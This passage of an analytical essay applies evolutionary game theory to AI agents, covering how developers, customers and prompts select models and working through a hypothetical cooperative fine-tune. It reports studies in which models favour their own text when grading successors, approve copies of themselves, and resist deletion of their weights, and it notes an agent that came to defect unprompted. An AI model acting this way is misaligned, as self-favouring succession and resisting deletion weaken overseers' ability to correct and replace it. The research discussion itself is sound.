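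The evidence that models favour their own work is mixed. Among the studies that Long and Teplica review, one found that models grading summaries favour their own. Another found that models can tell their own text from other writers', and that after fine-tuning, the models better at this also favoured their own text more. A third found that models could not consistently recognise their own answers, because they picked whichever answer they judged best.

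*Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) tests whether models link their own names with good words. The models tended to prefer the name of whichever model they took themselves to be at that moment, which suggests that the preference depends more on the name than on the weights. The researchers concede that the models may only have been playing a role. If so, a model under a false name would favour the wrong partners, and its favouritism would produce little assortment by actual type.

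### What would count as a type, a mutant and a payoff

The evolutionary models apply to AI agents only if one can say what spreads and what makes it spread. There are at least three ways in which people decide which agents there will be more of:

| Term | A developer picks a version to build on | Customers pick a model to buy | Users copy each other's prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Type** | The disposition that training gave the version | The disposition of the model on sale | The standing instructions |
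| **Mutant** | A candidate version in a small trial | A new release with few customers | An edited prompt that few agents use |
| **Material payoff** | Test scores, user ratings or revenue | Results for the customer, minus the price | Success in the user's tasks |
| **Reproduction** | Training continues from that version | The provider runs more copies | More agents run the prompt |

The third column describes much of what ordinary companies do. In Pan and colleagues' survey, 70% of the teams used an unmodified model and relied on prompts. If two companies rent the same model, their agents differ only in what each company adds, such as prompts and tools, and selection between the agents can act only on these differences.

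Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026), in *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, propose treating training on human feedback as cultural selection, in which people's ratings are the payoff and highly rated behaviour spreads. The way companies choose models fits this description. The teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed tried the strongest models available and kept whichever worked best. Three quarters of the teams in the study relied on expert opinion or A/B tests instead of formal benchmarks.

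None of these payoffs comes from an agent's dealings with other agents. If an agent drafts insurance forms and a clerk judges the drafts, how the agent would play a donation game doesn't affect how widely it spreads. The theorem is relevant only when people judge results that depend on how agents treat each other, as when agents negotiate or divide up work. But if a company has its current model grade the candidates to replace it, and the model gives higher scores to text like its own, the established type gains an advantage that doesn't depend on which agents meet.

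The measured spread of a type also depends on whether one counts use or spending. According to 岳, openly available models' share of US companies' token use rose from 11% to 19% in the year to September 2026, while their share of spending fell from 6% to 4%. This happened because the open models' average price had fallen to $0.13 per million tokens, compared with about $0.70 for closed models.

Agents may one day choose their own successors. Hao and Ho asked their models to approve making a copy that would not improve the work. The original models approved a copy of themselves 15% of the time and never approved a copy of an unrelated model. After being trained on the idea that they were their weights, the models approved copies of themselves 53% of the time and copies of an unrelated model 29% of the time. When given control over a successor, the trained models tended to build it as a continuation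 of themselves. Types that did this would reproduce partly by their own choice, which the evolutionary models do not allow for.

### A hypothetical fine-tune

Suppose a developer trains an existing model a little further so that the new version always cooperates, while the old version always defects. The figures here are invented. The new version runs 1% of the agents on the market. Every agent has 30% of its interactions inside teams of its own version and 70% with agents drawn at random from the whole market. Each interaction is a donation game.

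An agent of the new version meets its own kind in 30.7% of its interactions, 30% through the teams and 0.7% by chance. An agent of the old version meets the new one in 0.7% of its interactions, all by chance. The difference is 0.30, so σ is about 0.3. The figures are consistent, because meetings between the two versions make up 0.693% of all agents' interactions counted from either side. Alger and Weibull's model requires these two counts to be equal.

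The new version earns 0.307 × 1 − 0.693 × 1 = −0.386 on average. The old version earns 0.007 × 2 = 0.014. The new version earns 0.4 less, so the developer will drop it if they choose between the versions by these scores.

A larger market share would not help the new version. If it ran 55% of the agents, it would meet its own kind in 68.5% of its interactions, but the old version would meet the new one in 38.5% of its interactions. The difference would still be 0.30, and the new version would remain 0.4 behind.

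The new version spreads if more than half of agents' interactions are in teams of their own version. If the share stays at 30%, the new version spreads when the help is worth more than about 3.3 times what the helper gives up. An index of 0.3 is enough for a little cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 7, 5, 3 and 2, where homo moralis with κ = 0.3 cooperates about 15% of the time.

The make-up of the teams matters as much as their number. If a cautious trial puts only one copy of the new version in each team of old ones, σ is zero. It is also zero if the new trait is a line in the prompt of each team's lead agent and the helpers have other prompts, because no two agents in a team then share that line.

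Defectors can also invade a population of cooperating evidential reasoners at this index, as they could under random matching. If the old version consists of such reasoners, a rare fine-tune that defects earns 1.386 while the reasoners earn 0.986, even though they are right about their partners in 99.3% of their interactions.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Developers can instil a preference directly instead of waiting for selection to produce it. Lu and colleagues raised GPT-4o's κ by fine-tuning it, and a company that wanted cooperative agents could do something similar whatever the value of σ. It could also keep supplying them at a loss. In some of the models that Han and colleagues review, a small fraction of agents that always cooperate is enough to stabilise cooperation among others that adapt.

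The theorem's stability condition also covers every possible mutant, while developers build only a few candidates. A preference that is unstable under the theorem could therefore last for years if nobody builds the version that would beat it. How far this protects cooperative agents depends on how well developers control what they train, and they may not control it well. Kimi came to defect though nobody had written defection into its instructions, and Hao and Ho's models resisted the deletion of their weights more often after dialogues that never mentioned resistance.

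A more serious difference is that an agent acts for somebody else, its principal. When an agent in the donation game cooperates, its principal bears the cost and the other agent's principal gets the benefit. Suppose a buyer and a seller rent the same model for their negotiations. Both customers pay the provider, so it would like both copies to cooperate, which gives each customer 1 instead of 0. But a customer who switches alone to a defecting model gets 2.

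The degree of assortment, σ, therefore depends on who selects the model. If the provider compares versions by how satisfied its customers are when they all use the same one, assortment is complete. If each customer picks a model separately, σ is close to zero, unless customers who deal with each other tend to switch together.

Most evolutionary models of artificial agents assume that the agents are independent. Han and colleagues point out that companies own many agents and can coordinate them, and call for models in which both organisations and individual agents interact.

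Inside a team that works for one principal, the dilemma mostly disappears, because the principal bears the cost of any help and also gets the benefit. A causal reasoner that wants the principal to do well will help too, as it would with a shared reward in training. Kantian or evidential reasoning therefore often adds the least in the meetings that are most reliably between copies.

The theorem also assumes that types are private and that nobody chooses a partner, which Alger and Weibull say rules out mimicry. AI agents often know more about each other than that. A company knows which model it runs in its own teams and can put this in the instructions. If the cooperative fine-tune in the example could tell when it was in a team of its own version, and defected everywhere else, it would earn 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0 = 0.3 among the old defectors, against their 0. It would then spread at the same σ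 at which the unconditional cooperator disappeared.

An agent has more trouble identifying its own kind in dealings between companies, because it may have only the other side's word for which kind of agent it has met. As in the models of partner choice, a label protects cooperators only while defectors can't copy it. Even a truthful label that names the model leaves out the prompt, which may determine whether the agent cooperates.
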